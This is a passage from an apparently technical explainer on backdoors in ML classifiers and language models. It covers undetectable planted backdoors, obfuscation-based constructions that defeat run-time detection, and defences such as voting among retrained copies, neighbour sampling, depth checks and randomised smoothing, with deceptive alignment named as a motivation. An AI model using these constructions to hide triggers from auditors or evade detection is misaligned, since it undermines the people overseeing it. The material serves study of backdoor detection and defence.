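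Eggen and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, using ordinary photographs and biomedical images. They report consistently high success rates and negligible loss of accuracy, and none of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable.

Their results also make the distinction between a backdoor and an ordinary weakness less clear. They argue that all trained networks contain directions of this kind, so an attacker only has to identify one. Someone inspecting the weights for tampering would therefore be looking for a difference of degree between tampered and ordinary networks.

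### Undetectable with unlimited computing time

Unlike the constructions so far, the one by Bogdanov and colleagues doesn't rely on the detector's limited computing time. It also allows deep networks, whose later layers can be trained normally, on three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed matrix A of Gaussian numbers that compresses n inputs into m, with m much smaller than n. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

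The backdoor lets an attacker change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, but unlike Snoogle's, it doesn't let the attacker choose the output. If a system compares images by their outputs, for example, the attacker could make it treat two different pictures as a match.

In the simplest case, m = 1 and A is a single list of random numbers. Suppose the list has 30 numbers, and we want to put a plus or a minus in front of each so that the total is as close to zero as possible. There are about a billion ways to choose the signs, and the best one typically brings the total within about a hundred-millionth of zero. A computer can find it by trying them all. With a thousand numbers, there are far too many choices to try, and no known efficient method comes close to the best total.

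The attacker first chooses a list of signs, z, which serves as the key, and then draws random first-layer weights, A, that nearly cancel when multiplied by those signs and added up. Adding z to an input x barely changes the first layer's output, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero.

An honest matrix also has sign patterns that nearly cancel, although nobody can find them. The attacker's method produces each matrix with probability proportional to the number of these patterns it has. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number hardly varies between matrices, as long as the attacker doesn't require a closer cancellation than honest matrices allow. Backdoored matrices therefore have almost the same distribution as honest ones. An auditor with unlimited time could find z in a backdoored network, but she would also find a similar pattern in an honest one.

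This part of the proof needs no hardness assumption. The proof uses cryptography only to show that the key gives its holder an advantage. Under standard lattice assumptions, no efficient algorithm without the key can find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close, and the key holder's advantage grows exponentially with n/m. A developer could also use such a key legitimately, to prove that it had trained a particular model.

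However, the two distributions are not identical. Any detector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor, and a simple test comes close to that limit by adding up the squares of all the entries in A. The total is slightly smaller in a backdoored matrix because the attacker has shrunk the matrix in one direction.

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes. The first layer compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers, and a simple classifier using the network's output was right about 89 per cent of the time. They left the exact statistical distance at this size for future work, but a rough calculation suggests it isn't tiny. The squares of the 200,704 entries add up to about 200,704 on average in an honest matrix and to about 256 less in a backdoored one, with a random scatter of about 630. If half the models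 had backdoors, an auditor who looked only at this total would be right about 58 per cent of the time. That is too weak to prove anything against a supplier from one model, but a few hundred models from the same supplier would show the difference clearly.

The auditor faces this comparison only if the network is supposed to have a frozen random first layer. Some developers use random matrices to compress data, so the honest distribution is natural, but it doesn't describe a network in which training adjusts every layer.

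In a separate test, the researchers planted much stronger keys in matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. The planted patterns cancelled 200 to 400 million times more closely than the best patterns three search algorithms found. But matrices of that size without a planted key contain no patterns that cancel nearly as closely, so the statistical theorem no longer applies, and a detector with unlimited time could recognise the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that every efficient detector would still fail, but they have not proved it.

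## Can a trigger be recognised when it is used?

A bank that cannot tell whether its classifier has a backdoor may still be able to tell that a particular decision is suspect. Christiano and colleagues proved that this is possible if the trigger is chosen at random and the backdoor changes few enough of the classifier's other answers. This limit depends on how complicated the classifier is allowed to be.

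### The game

The result concerns a game between an attacker, here Snoogle, and a defender, the bank. Both know a class F of functions, such as all loan classifiers of a certain design, and Snoogle also knows the bank's detection method.

1. Snoogle chooses a distribution D of applications and an original classifier f from F.
2. Chance draws one application x* from D. It might belong to a customer who turns out to be willing to pay a bribe.
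3. Snoogle chooses a backdoored classifier f* from F. It must give x* the opposite answer to f, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of applications drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the bank receives f with a fresh random application x, or f* with x*. The bank answers "accept" if it thinks it has the original and "reject" if it thinks it has the backdoor.

The bank gets the full description of the classifier it receives and can run it on more applications drawn from D. If Snoogle's f* breaks either condition in step 3, the bank wins whenever the coin selects f*, whatever the bank answers. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A confidence of 1/2 is worthless because guessing wins half the time.

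In this game, Snoogle alters the classifier to suit the customer, who submits an unaltered application. The bank therefore cannot tell the trigger from any other application by looking at it. In exchange, Snoogle cannot search for a convenient trigger.

### Why the trigger comes after the original

If Snoogle could choose the trigger, it could take any two classifiers that nearly always agree and pick an application on which they differ. Either classifier could then equally be the original. Drawing the trigger at random breaks this symmetry, but only if the draw happens after Snoogle has committed to f.

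For example, suppose F consists of fraud filters that each block one card number out of a billion, and D makes all the numbers equally likely. If Snoogle sees x* before choosing f, it can choose the filter that blocks x* as f and one that blocks another random number as f*. The two filters disagree on only two numbers in a billion. In effect, Snoogle has removed a backdoor from f and presented the repaired filter, f*, as the tampered one. Whichever way the coin lands, the bank receives a filter that blocks one random number and an unrelated random number to check, so no method can beat guessing, even with unlimited computing time.

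Under the actual rules, Snoogle must choose f first. The number x* is then drawn at random, and f almost certainly lets it through, so f* has to block it. Each filter blocks only one number, so f* must be the filter for x*. The bank then receives a filter together with the one number it blocks, which would happen only once in a billion honest draws. The bank can therefore reject whenever the filter blocks the number that came with it, and it will almost never be wrong.

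### How much freedom the attacker has

Snoogle needs to change one answer while changing almost none of the others, which is difficult for some classes of function. Suppose that every classifier in F approves applicants above some income and refuses the rest. The original cut-off is £30,000, and the customer with the bribe earns £20,000. To approve this customer, Snoogle has to lower the cut-off to £20,000, which also approves everyone in between. That exceeds the limit ε unless very few applicants have incomes in that range. The customer is chosen at random, so the probability that their income is close enough to the cut-off is at most about 2ε.

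Suppose instead that F contains every possible list of yes-or-no answers for d applicants. Snoogle fills in the original list by tossing coins and later reverses the entry for x*. The result is still a list of coin tosses, so the bank cannot tell that anyone has changed it.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this freedom. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, it contains a function that produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class of all lists for d applicants has VC dimension d. Income cut-offs have VC dimension 1, because they can label any single income either way, but no cut-off approves the lower of two incomes and refuses the higher. The card filters also have VC dimension 1, which shows that a simple class does not help the bank if Snoogle sees the trigger too early. According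 to the Alignment Research Center, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

Christiano and colleagues' main theorem says that, for a class of VC dimension d, the highest confidence any defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)).

The symbol Θ hides a constant factor. The proof shows that the best defender's probability of failure is at least about dε/2 and at most 15dε, up to a maximum of 1/2, which is the probability of failure when guessing. So the bank can be confident only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

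The lower limit on how often the bank fails comes from the argument about lists. Snoogle picks d inputs that F shatters, gives d − 1 of them probability ε each, and gives the last one the remaining probability. It labels the d − 1 rare inputs at random and reverses the label of x* if x* is one of them. The bank can only guess about these rare inputs, which come up with total probability (d − 1)ε, so it fails with probability (d − 1)ε/2.

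### A vote among copies

To reach the upper limit, the bank tries to work out what f would have decided about the application in hand. It may not have f, but the suspect classifier agrees with f on nearly all applications. So the bank draws some ordinary applications, labels them with the suspect classifier, trains a new classifier on them and runs it on the application in hand. It repeats this many times with fresh samples, and rejects if most of the new classifiers disagree with the suspect one about that application. The Alignment Research Center calls the method "distillation plus ensembling". Christiano and colleagues adapted it from a 2022 result by Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned training data.

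The bank has to choose carefully how many examples to give each copy. With m − 1 examples, a learning method due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth mispredicts a new random input with probability at most d/m, so larger samples make better copies. But f* differs from f on each example with probability at most ε, and a copy trained on an example where they differ may learn the backdoor. Setting m just above 1/(5ε) keeps the chance that a sample contains any such example to at most 1/5.

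Voting deals with the contamination. Because the samples are independent, the chance that a quarter or more of r copies have a contaminated sample is at most exp(−r/200), or about one in 22,000 for 2,000 copies. Voting is less effective against ordinary mistakes, because some applications are hard to predict and many copies may get the same ones wrong. The chance that a quarter or more of the copies make an ordinary mistake about x* is at most 4d/m. When the bank has the original classifier, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2d/m. The average of these two bounds is 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

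Suppose the class has VC dimension one million and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a billion (ε = 10⁻⁹). Each copy needs about 200 million examples, and the bank fails at most about 1.5 per cent of the time. No method could guarantee a failure rate below about 0.05 per cent. If the backdoor may change one answer in ten million (ε = 10⁻⁷), each copy can safely use only about two million examples, and the formula gives a bound of 150 per cent, which guarantees nothing. A better method might still exist, since the lower limit on any method's failure rate is only about 5 per cent.

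Even with the favourable figures, false alarms could be a problem in practice. In the game, a trigger appears half the time, whereas a real bank might receive one trigger in a million applications. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which the bound allows at ε = 10⁻⁹, would send as many as 10,000 honest applications to a loan officer along with the trigger.

A backdoor that changes one answer in 10³⁸ is too rare to find by random testing, but under the theorem its rarity helps the voting defence by making ε tiny. The defence also doesn't depend on inspecting the weights, so disguising them doesn't help an attacker defeat it.

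However, the guarantee covers only a trigger drawn at random from D. The doctored applications in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions are not random draws, and copies trained on ordinary applications might give any answer to them. A random trigger is also a questionable model of deceptive alignment, where nobody chooses the trigger at random.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which the attacker chooses the inputs. The defender trains a model and shows it to the attacker, who replies with a batch of inputs. The defender must either answer them accurately or recognise that they aren't ordinary data. A bounded VC dimension again makes defence possible, even if the attacker has unlimited computing time. For some harder tasks, Głuch and colleagues use encryption to construct inputs that every efficient defender mistakes for ordinary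 data and answers inaccurately. They call their game incomparable with Christiano and colleagues', because their attacker chooses the inputs but not the distribution, while Christiano and colleagues' attacker chooses the distribution but not the trigger. Their defender also trains the model, so a bank that bought its classifier from Snoogle cannot rely on their result.

### Sampling the neighbours of a model

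Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that does not require training copies. The bank draws one function h at random from F, favouring functions close to the suspect classifier f′, and accepts if h and f′ agree about the application. The probability of drawing h is proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m·|h − f′|),

where |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs on which the two functions disagree, P is a starting distribution over F, and a larger m makes the draw favour close functions more strongly. Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution.

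To see why it works, suppose first that the bank could centre the draw on the original f. x* was picked at random after Snoogle had fixed f, so a random neighbour of f is as likely to be right about x* as about any other application. In reality the bank may have to centre the draw on f*, but f and f* are so close that moving the centre from one to the other multiplies the probability of drawing any given h by at most exp(2mε). If m = 1/ε, this factor is e², or about 7.4, so the bank's neighbour is wrong about x* at most 7.4 times as often as a neighbour of f would be.

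With a suitable P, the probability of failure is at most a constant times dε·log(1/(dε)). This bound is worse than the voting defence's by the logarithmic factor, which is about 7 when dε is one in a thousand. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless consider the method more promising for real backdoors. It needs only one draw, which the bank might approximate by adding Gaussian noise to the suspect model's weights. That would take much less computation than training a new model. The bank can also check how often these noisy copies agree with the suspect model on ordinary inputs, to find out how far to trust them here.

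*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a working detector that also samples models near the suspect one but measures something different. It nudges the trained weights at random many times and records the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, on the suspect input and on a small set of trusted examples. It computes the suspect input's loss against the model's own answer, because nobody knows the right one. The losses should rise and fall together if the model handles the suspect input the same way as the trusted examples, while the loss on the suspect input should move more independently if a backdoor produced the answer.

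The detector's average effectiveness rating on image classifiers, across seven attacks and four datasets, was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models it scored at least 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, including on models with internal activations disguised to fool other detectors. Keenan and colleagues argue that the detector works because a stealthy backdoor must depend on combinations of weights that hardly affect normal answers, since otherwise it would damage the model's accuracy. This explanation is plausible for the attacks they tested, but unlike the Boltzmann theorem, it gives no bound on failure against the worst attacker.

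### Defending and learning

The theorem about VC dimension allows the bank unlimited computing time. The voting defence in its original form needs this because it uses Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's learning method, which takes exponential time to search through ways of orienting the edges of a large graph.

Christiano and colleagues therefore define a second, stricter property. A class is efficiently defendable if the bank can keep its probability of failure below any chosen δ in time polynomial in the input length n and in 1/δ. This only has to hold when ε is smaller than some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ. Without that condition, hardly any class would qualify, because even a bank with unlimited time can't meet the δ bound when ε is too large.

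Every class that is efficiently PAC-learnable is also efficiently defendable. The bank runs the same vote but trains each copy with the PAC learner. It sets the learner to have an error of at most δ/12 with probability at least 1 − δ/12, so each copy mispredicts a random application with probability at most δ/6. The learner needs only a polynomial number of examples, m, for this, and the vote works as long as ε is below about 1/(5m). Slightly more than 200·ln(1/δ) copies are enough.

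With income cut-offs, for example, a bank that wants to win at least 94 per cent of the time needs 563 copies, each trained on about 1,060 decisions. This works against any backdoor that changes fewer than about one decision in 5,300. Such a simple class requires far less effort, since Snoogle can rarely find a valid f* in it, but the same method works for every learnable class.

The proof assumes that f and f* both belong to F, but real models only approximately fit any class simple enough to learn. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies repairs that do not need this assumption. An older theorem by Feldman, cited in the paper, implies that if such a repair must work for every distribution, it is no easier than learning a clean model from random examples, even with query access to the suspect model. The paper's repairs are therefore limited to particular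 kinds of distribution.

A bank could also try to learn the trigger rule itself, instead of the classifier's normal behaviour. With enough labelled examples, this works against the poisoned-label backdoors that Kaneko studied, but in Christiano and colleagues' game Snoogle can use other kinds too. Kaneko tested this approach on three published attacks on language models, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with accuracies of 86, 79 and 90 per cent respectively. The defender's models, trained on the same number of labelled examples, reached 84, 80 and 88 per cent.

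A defender without labelled triggers has to find some first. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers and labelled them by watching the backdoored model's responses. When the trigger rule required only one or two phrases, this method worked as well as having the true labels. When the rule required three to eight phrases to appear together, the method needed roughly three times as many examples as with true labels. With ten phrases, most runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy within 10,000 examples.

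A class can be defended even if it can't be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues show this with a random oracle, an idealised public function whose output on each input is fixed by a coin toss. Their class has one function for each n-bit key K, and the function's value at x is the oracle's output on K followed by x. Any two keys give unrelated coin tosses, so their functions disagree on about half of all inputs. Snoogle therefore can't find an f* close enough to f, and the bank wins by accepting everything. But nobody can learn the class efficiently, because a learner can't use the function's values on some inputs to predict the rest without finding the key, and there are 2ⁿ keys to try.

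This defence is trivial because no valid attack exists. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the class by letting each function have one exceptional input, written openly into its description. Snoogle can now plant a backdoor by making x* the exception, and the bank can detect its use by checking whether the current application matches the exception in the description. The extended class remains unlearnable. Christiano and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and it depends on the attacker leaving the exception readable in the description.

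They conjecture that one-way functions could replace the random oracle. The difficulty is that a pseudorandom function family built from one-way functions might have two keys that produce nearly the same function, which would give Snoogle a valid f*.

Christiano and colleagues also had no natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Small decision trees come close, since the bank can check an input faster than anyone could learn the tree. The class of all polynomial-size circuits is too rich to defend efficiently if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Between these two, the paper proposes circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate. Cryptographers have evidence that this class is not efficiently learnable, since an efficient learner for it could also compute discrete cube roots, which they believe is hard. The paper leaves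 open whether the class is efficiently defendable.

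## When does obfuscation defeat run-time detection?

If Snoogle can use any polynomial-size Boolean circuit, it can plant a backdoor that the bank cannot efficiently detect at run time, even though the trigger is chosen at random. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns n input bits into an answer, and "polynomial size" means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Christiano and colleagues prove the backdoor result assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. It is Theorem 5.5 in the current version of their paper and Theorem 5.2 in the Alignment Research Center's blog post about it.

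The two circuits in the proof disagree on just one input out of 2ⁿ, and in polynomial time the bank can't do noticeably better than guessing. This is a strong result because a small ε normally helps the bank. With unlimited time, the bank would win almost every game. For example, if applications are 100 bits long and the circuit's description takes up a trillion bits, the VC dimension is at most a trillion, and the vote among copies fails with probability at most about 10⁻¹⁷.

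### A key with one answer missing

The attack starts from a pseudorandom function. A secret key K determines a yes-or-no answer for each of the 2ⁿ inputs, and no efficient algorithm without K can tell these answers from coin tosses. If the function is puncturable, whoever holds K can make a "punctured" key for any chosen input x*, which gives the right answer on every other input. Someone who knows x* but has only the punctured key still can't guess the answer at x* noticeably better than chance.

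Cryptographers can build such a function from any one-way function, using a method that Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali published in 1986. They first build a pseudorandom generator that stretches one random string into two. Applying the generator repeatedly produces a binary tree of strings with the key at its root. Each bit of the input selects a branch, left for 0 and right for 1, and the function outputs the first bit of the string at the end of the path.

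For example, let n = 3 and x* = 101. The route to x* passes through the positions 1, 10 and 101. The punctured key consists of the strings beside this route, at 0, 11 and 100. The string at 0 yields the answers for all four inputs that begin with 0, the string at 11 yields two more, and the string at 100 yields one. Only the answer for 101 is missing, and nobody can efficiently compute it from these three strings. With 100-bit inputs, the punctured key contains 100 strings and covers all but one of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

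### From the original circuit to the backdoored one

Snoogle picks a key K at random, writes a circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with K, and obfuscates it. The obfuscated circuit is the original, f. All inputs are equally likely. Once x* has been drawn at random, Snoogle punctures K at x* and writes a second program, which gives the wrong answer on x* and uses the punctured key on every other input. Snoogle obfuscates this program to get f*. Without obfuscation, the bank could read x* in the program.

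The bank has to distinguish the honest pair, f and a random input x, from the backdoored pair, f* and the trigger x*. The proof uses an intermediate circuit that the bank never receives. This circuit is built like f*, with the punctured key and a stored answer for x*, but the stored answer is correct. The proof gets from the honest pair to the backdoored pair in three changes.

1. *Replace x with x\*, and keep f.* Snoogle fixed f before chance drew x*, so x* is just another random input. The two pairs have exactly the same distribution, and this change needs no assumption.
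2. *Replace f with the intermediate circuit.* The programs behind these two circuits give the same answer on every input. Snoogle pads the shorter one with useless gates until they are equally large. iO then guarantees that no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated forms apart.
3. *Replace the correct stored answer with the wrong one.* The result is f*. iO guarantees nothing here, because the two programs behave differently at x*. This change relies on the puncturable function, and so on one-way functions.

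To see why the bank can't notice the change of stored answer, suppose that some efficient detector rejects f* 60 per cent of the time and the intermediate circuit 50 per cent of the time. Someone who has only x* and the punctured key could use this detector to guess the missing answer. She picks an answer by tossing a coin, stores it in the program, obfuscates the program and runs the detector on the result. She keeps her guess if the detector accepts and switches if it rejects. She is then right 55 per cent of the time, which contradicts the security of the puncturable function. She has to run the obfuscator herself, so the proof also needs the obfuscator to be efficient.

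Each change alters a detector's behaviour by a negligible amount at most, and three negligible amounts still add up to a negligible one.

Anyone who holds the unpunctured key K can catch the trigger by computing the answer at x* with K and comparing it with the circuit's answer. The bank can't do this because f* contains only the punctured key, and f contains K only in obfuscated form. The Alignment Research Center hopes that a record of how a model was trained could similarly help a defender.

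The theorem concerns the class of circuits as a whole, so it does not imply that Snoogle could hide a backdoor in every circuit in it. The original circuit in the proof gives answers that look random, so it would be useless for deciding loans. A vote among copies would still protect a classifier with a learnable rule, such as an income cut-off. But a useful classifier might be unpredictable on some inputs. If Snoogle's classifier settled borderline cases with a pseudorandom function, supposedly as a fair tie-break, the same proof would apply to triggers among those cases.

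### How secure is obfuscation?

Barak and colleagues proposed iO in 2001, after proving that a stronger form of obfuscation is impossible for general programs. For a long time, nobody knew whether iO itself was possible. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, note that all earlier constructions relied on assumptions that cryptographers had invented for the purpose, several of which others then broke. Their own construction, which appeared at a conference in 2021, uses four assumptions that researchers had already studied for other reasons:

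- *Learning With Errors (LWE).* Linear equations in a secret list of numbers look random if every right-hand side contains a small error.
- *Learning Parity with Noise (LPN).* Linear equations also look random if most are exact and a small fraction have completely random right-hand sides.
- *A local pseudorandom generator.* Some generator produces substantially more bits than it receives, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
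- *A Diffie–Hellman assumption for bilinear maps.* In certain algebraic groups, someone who sees gˣ and gʸ can't tell gˣʸ from a random element. A bilinear map is an operation that combines elements of two such groups.

The construction requires these problems to have "subexponential" security, which is stronger than security against polynomial-time attacks. They must resist algorithms that take 2^(n^c) steps, for some constant c above zero. A later paper by Jain, Lin and Sahai removed the need to assume LWE is hard.

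A large quantum computer would break the assumption about bilinear maps. Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026), in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, report that nobody has built iO from well-founded assumptions that would survive this. Nor has anyone found a general barrier to doing so. (Their own impossibility result concerns the obfuscation of quantum programs.)

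Most attempts at a replacement use LWE with "hints", extra information that lets users of an obfuscated program recover its outputs but may also reveal the secret. *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025) lists attacks or counterexamples against all the earlier assumptions of this kind that it examines. It proposes a new assumption whose hints look random by themselves, which blocks the known attacks, but this assumption has had far less scrutiny than LWE.

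*Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) shows that, assuming LWE is hard, a suitable obfuscator for pseudorandom functions would be enough to build an obfuscator for all circuits. Snoogle's attack obfuscates a pseudorandom function, so the special case that matters most to the attack is about as hard to achieve as the general one.

However, the attack may not need iO. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a *private* puncturable function, whose punctured key hides the location of the missing answer, might be enough. Cryptographers have known how to build these from LWE since 2017, and no known quantum algorithm breaks LWE. If the suggestion is right, the impossibility result would have a much firmer basis. Breaking every candidate for iO would invalidate the present proof, but it would not give the bank a defence.

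Obfuscation is also still too slow for any real classifier. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) claims to remove one major source of overhead, but another still dominates. In May 2026, the roadmap of PSE, a research group connected with the Ethereum blockchain, set a goal of obfuscating a program with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of that year. PSE described this as the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table. A program with 20 input bits has only about a million possible inputs, so its owner could publish a table of all the answers. A classifier that takes greyscale photographs of 256 by 256 pixels has more than 500,000 input bits.

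### Counting the questions in a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, each about a single bit of the input. In a bank's tree, the first question might be whether the applicant has a job. Depending on the answer, the next might be whether she owns a house or whether she has other debts. Each path ends at a leaf, which contains the decision. If all inputs are equally likely, the bank can defend any tree with a polynomial number of leaves by counting the questions on the current application's path and rejecting the application if there are too many.

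Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves. A random application reaches a particular leaf at depth 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, because it must match 20 answers. The probability of reaching *any* leaf at depth 20 or more is therefore at most 1,000/2²⁰, just under 0.1 per cent. If the bank rejects whenever the path has 20 or more questions, fewer than one honest application in a thousand will cause a false alarm.

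Snoogle, meanwhile, wants to reverse the decision on x* and change at most one decision in a trillion. The original and backdoored trees disagree about every application that follows the same path as x* in both, so these applications can make up at most a trillionth of the total. They include every application that matches x* on all the bits checked along either path. If the paths had 10 and 15 questions, that would be at least one application in 2²⁵ (about 34 million), which is far too many. To stay within the limit, the two paths need at least 40 questions between them. The original path almost certainly has fewer than 20, since x* is random, so the backdoored path has at least 21. The bank therefore rejects it.

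For a tree with s leaves, the bank rejects if 2^(−depth) is at most δ/s. Christiano and colleagues prove that this strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below δ²/s².

This takes about as long as running the tree once, and the bank needs no other applications. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns these trees from uniformly random examples alone. Efficient algorithms do exist if the learner can choose the inputs. The bank can do this because it has the tree, so it could also use the vote among copies here. However, those algorithms generally need a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to n.

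Christiano and colleagues call the depth check a "mechanistic" defence because it examines how the model reached its answer. The voting defence relies instead on what a freshly trained copy would have answered. This reliance is a serious weakness for detecting deceptive alignment, because the training process that produced a deceptive model might also produce deceptive copies. A mechanistic defence might instead detect the part of the model that computes whether the model is still in training, if that part is active on triggers and inactive on most other inputs.

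The proof for decision trees depends on the inputs being uniformly distributed. If nearly all real applicants gave the same answers to the first 25 questions, most honest applications would follow a long path, and the bank would reject them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant over large regions, perhaps even when some inputs are more likely than others.

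### A backdoor spread across ordinary gates

The bank could try to extend the check to Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with AND, OR and NOT. For each gate, it would record the pattern of 0s and 1s that the current application sends in, and work out how often a random application would produce the same pattern. A rare pattern would suggest a trigger.

Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this method. In a version with four bits, the original is x₄x₃, where writing two bits side by side means AND. The backdoored formula is

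((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂ OR x₄x₃)x₃.

The two formulas disagree only on the input 1110. Longer versions add another layer of the same kind for each extra bit, and the trigger is always a string of 1s followed by a single 0.

The last bit hides the trigger. When it is 1, which happens for half of all inputs, each layer passes on the newest bit, which behaves like a fresh coin toss. When the last bit is 0, the value stays at 1 only as long as every bit so far has been 1. On the trigger, each gate receives a pattern that it often receives when the last bit is 1. Every gate receives every possible pattern at least one time in eight. Only the combination of patterns across the whole formula is rare, so checking one gate at a time misses it.

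Simple algebra exposes the backdoor. Multiplying out the brackets turns the formula into

x₁x₂x₃ OR x₄x₃.

The term x₁x₂x₃ makes the formula output 1 on the trigger. In a version with 41 bits, the corresponding term is a product of 40 bits and equals 1 on only about one random input in a trillion, so a gate-by-gate check of the rewritten formula would catch it. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that a mechanistic defence might begin by rewriting the formula. But if one-way functions and iO exist, no efficient rewriting procedure can make this check work for every circuit, because that procedure would contradict Theorem 5.5.

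### Shallow circuits and neural networks

Theorem 5.5 leaves open whether a bank can efficiently defend circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth (Question 7.1 in the paper). A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If the depth is logarithmic, doubling the number of input bits adds only a fixed number of gates to that path. These circuits compute exactly the same functions as Boolean formulas of polynomial size, so Read's example is relevant to them.

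The obfuscated circuits in the theorem's proof may be much deeper than this. The proof would carry over if someone found a secure obfuscator whose output always had logarithmic depth.

If the assumptions of Theorem 5.5 hold, no efficient defence can cover all neural networks of polynomial size, because any circuit can be converted into a neural network. But networks with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision are a narrower class. Each layer mainly multiplies numbers and adds up long lists of them, which a circuit of logarithmic depth can also do. An efficient defence for such circuits would therefore also cover these networks, but proving that the circuits have no efficient defence might not rule out one for the networks.

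A single pass through a language model fits this description fairly well. But when the model writes a long answer, it feeds each new word back in as input, so the whole computation can be much deeper than one pass.

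## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

A bank that can't tell whether its classifier has a backdoor could still try to make it safe. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Several methods exist, but the ones with strong guarantees work only if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern.

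### More training

The obvious remedy is for the bank to train the classifier a little more on its own data. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, and many such changes might break a delicate backdoor. The bank would hope that this takes far fewer steps than training a classifier from scratch.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that further training can fail completely to remove a backdoor. They show how to convert any network into one that computes the same function but that gradient descent never changes, whatever the loss function. The new network is about three times as large and has one extra layer.

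1. Three copies of the original network read the same input.
2. A new output unit takes a majority vote of the three copies.
3. If someone changes one weight inside a copy, at most that copy's vote changes, and the other two outvote it.
4. If someone slightly changes a weight in the voting unit, nothing happens either, because the vote is always unanimous.

Since no small change to a single weight affects the output, every derivative is zero and gradient descent stays where it started.

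The theorem rules out any guarantee that further training removes backdoors from all networks, but this particular network would be easy to recognise. The bank would notice that training had left every weight unchanged, and an engineer who looked inside would find three identical blocks. The proof also uses units that output only 0 or 1, whereas developers normally use units whose output changes gradually. The output of a 0-or-1 unit is flat except where it jumps, so gradient descent makes hardly any progress on these networks even without the extra copies.

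The signature backdoor survives further training more naturally. When an application has no valid signature, the checker outputs zero, and in most designs small changes to its weights leave that output at zero. The bank can't forge signatures, so its training data never activate the checker. In those designs, the derivatives for the checker's weights are therefore zero, and further training can adjust the rest of the classifier while leaving the checker intact. This argument doesn't cover weight decay, a common practice that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, including those whose derivative is zero.

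### Averaging over noisy copies

The bank can instead leave the weights unchanged and average the classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of each application, a method called randomised smoothing. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a model h whose scores lie between −1 and 1. The smoothed score h̃(x) is the average of h(x + t), where each entry of t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. About 1,060 noisy copies are enough to estimate this average to within 0.1 with 99 per cent probability, however long the application is.

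The theorem has two parts:

- |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖, so nearby inputs get similar scores.
- The average error of h̃ exceeds that of h by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of entries in the input.

The limit on how fast the score can change holds for every h, including one chosen maliciously. The limit on the error assumes that the true score is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, and that the inputs are spread uniformly over some region. Adding more noise improves protection but reduces accuracy.

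The theorem's guarantee can be very weak for realistic inputs. For example, a 512-bit signature might be hidden in the last bits of the pixels of a 256 by 256 photograph, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Writing the signature moves the photograph a distance of at most about 0.09. Guaranteeing that this changes the smoothed score by no more than 0.25 requires a σ of about 1.4, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The extra error could then be as large as 700L. Keeping it below 0.1 would require a true score that varies by less than 0.04 across all possible photographs, so a classifier would be unnecessary.

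A different theorem, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), gives better figures because it uses the classifier's actual behaviour on each input. *Backdoors in ML*, notes from an MIT lecture by Alam and Saalmann (2026), states it for classifiers that output a label. If a fraction p of the noisy copies of an input get the same label, the smoothed classifier gives that label to everything within a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. If p is 99 per cent, the distance is 2.33σ. In the photograph, σ = 0.04 would then be enough to cover the signature. Noise of that size, about ten brightness levels out of 255, scrambles the last bits so thoroughly that hardly any noisy copy still contains a valid signature.

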